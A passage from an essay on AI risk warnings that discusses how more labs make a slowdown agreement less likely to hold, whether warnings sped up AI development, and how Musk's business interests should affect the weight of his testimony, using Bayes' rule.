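More labs also make it harder to agree on a slowdown. Suppose each lab independently has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement. With two labs, the chance that both keep it is 0.9² = 81%. With six labs, the number that signed the White House Accord, the chance that all keep it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

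It is hard to tell how much the warnings sped up AI development. Google's researchers invented the transformer without OpenAI's help, and chips would have become cheaper anyway, so others would probably have built large language models within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic also did much of the work on training models from human feedback and testing them for dangerous behaviour. Without serious competitors, Google might have done less of this work or published less. My guess is that the new labs brought today's AI forward by a few years at most, though even that would matter if safety research takes decades.

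But steps 2 to 4 are to blame rather than the warning, which is only step 1. Hawking and Musk both accepted step 1, but Hawking asked for research while Musk started two labs. Even if the warnings did speed up the race, that is no reason to think they are false.

### What a motive can and can't discredit

Musk's interests are an easier target for his critics. The pause proposed in 2023 would have helped him catch up. In 2026 his interests conflict. A slowdown would help xAI against stronger competitors, but SpaceX also rents out data centres to Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). He reportedly renamed the chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". SpaceX earns more from those rentals if the race continues.

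A commercial motive affects how much weight Musk's warning deserves, and we can calculate the effect with Bayes' rule. Suppose he had an 80% chance of warning about AI whether or not it was dangerous, because warning helps his business either way. The ratio of the two chances would be 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so his warning would leave the odds of danger unchanged. If he had only a 40% chance of warning when AI was safe, the ratio would be 2 and his warning would double the odds. It would be evidence against danger only if he were more likely to warn when AI was safe than when it was dangerous, and an ordinary commercial motive doesn't have that effect.

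Musk's self-interest can make his testimony worthless as evidence for his warnings, but it can't turn that testimony into evidence against them. His self-interest matters most where he offered only testimony, as in his speech to the governors. It matters very little for arguments and experiments that other people can check. Hawking's argument about competence, for example, is just as strong whatever the motives of the person making it.

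Musk's record doesn't fit a purely commercial motive very well either. He was warning about AI in 2014, before he had an AI company of his own. In August 2024, after founding xAI, he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a safety bill that would have covered xAI and that OpenAI opposed. The governor vetoed it. Supporting a bill that could cost his own company money is better evidence of sincerity than three words on social media, though it doesn't show that his warnings were right.

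Anyone who discounts Musk's warnings because of his business interests should discount his reassurances too. He has more to gain from reassuring people now than he had from warning them in 2014. The Economist notes that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests", since he is building the robots and AI systems that are supposed to bring abundance.
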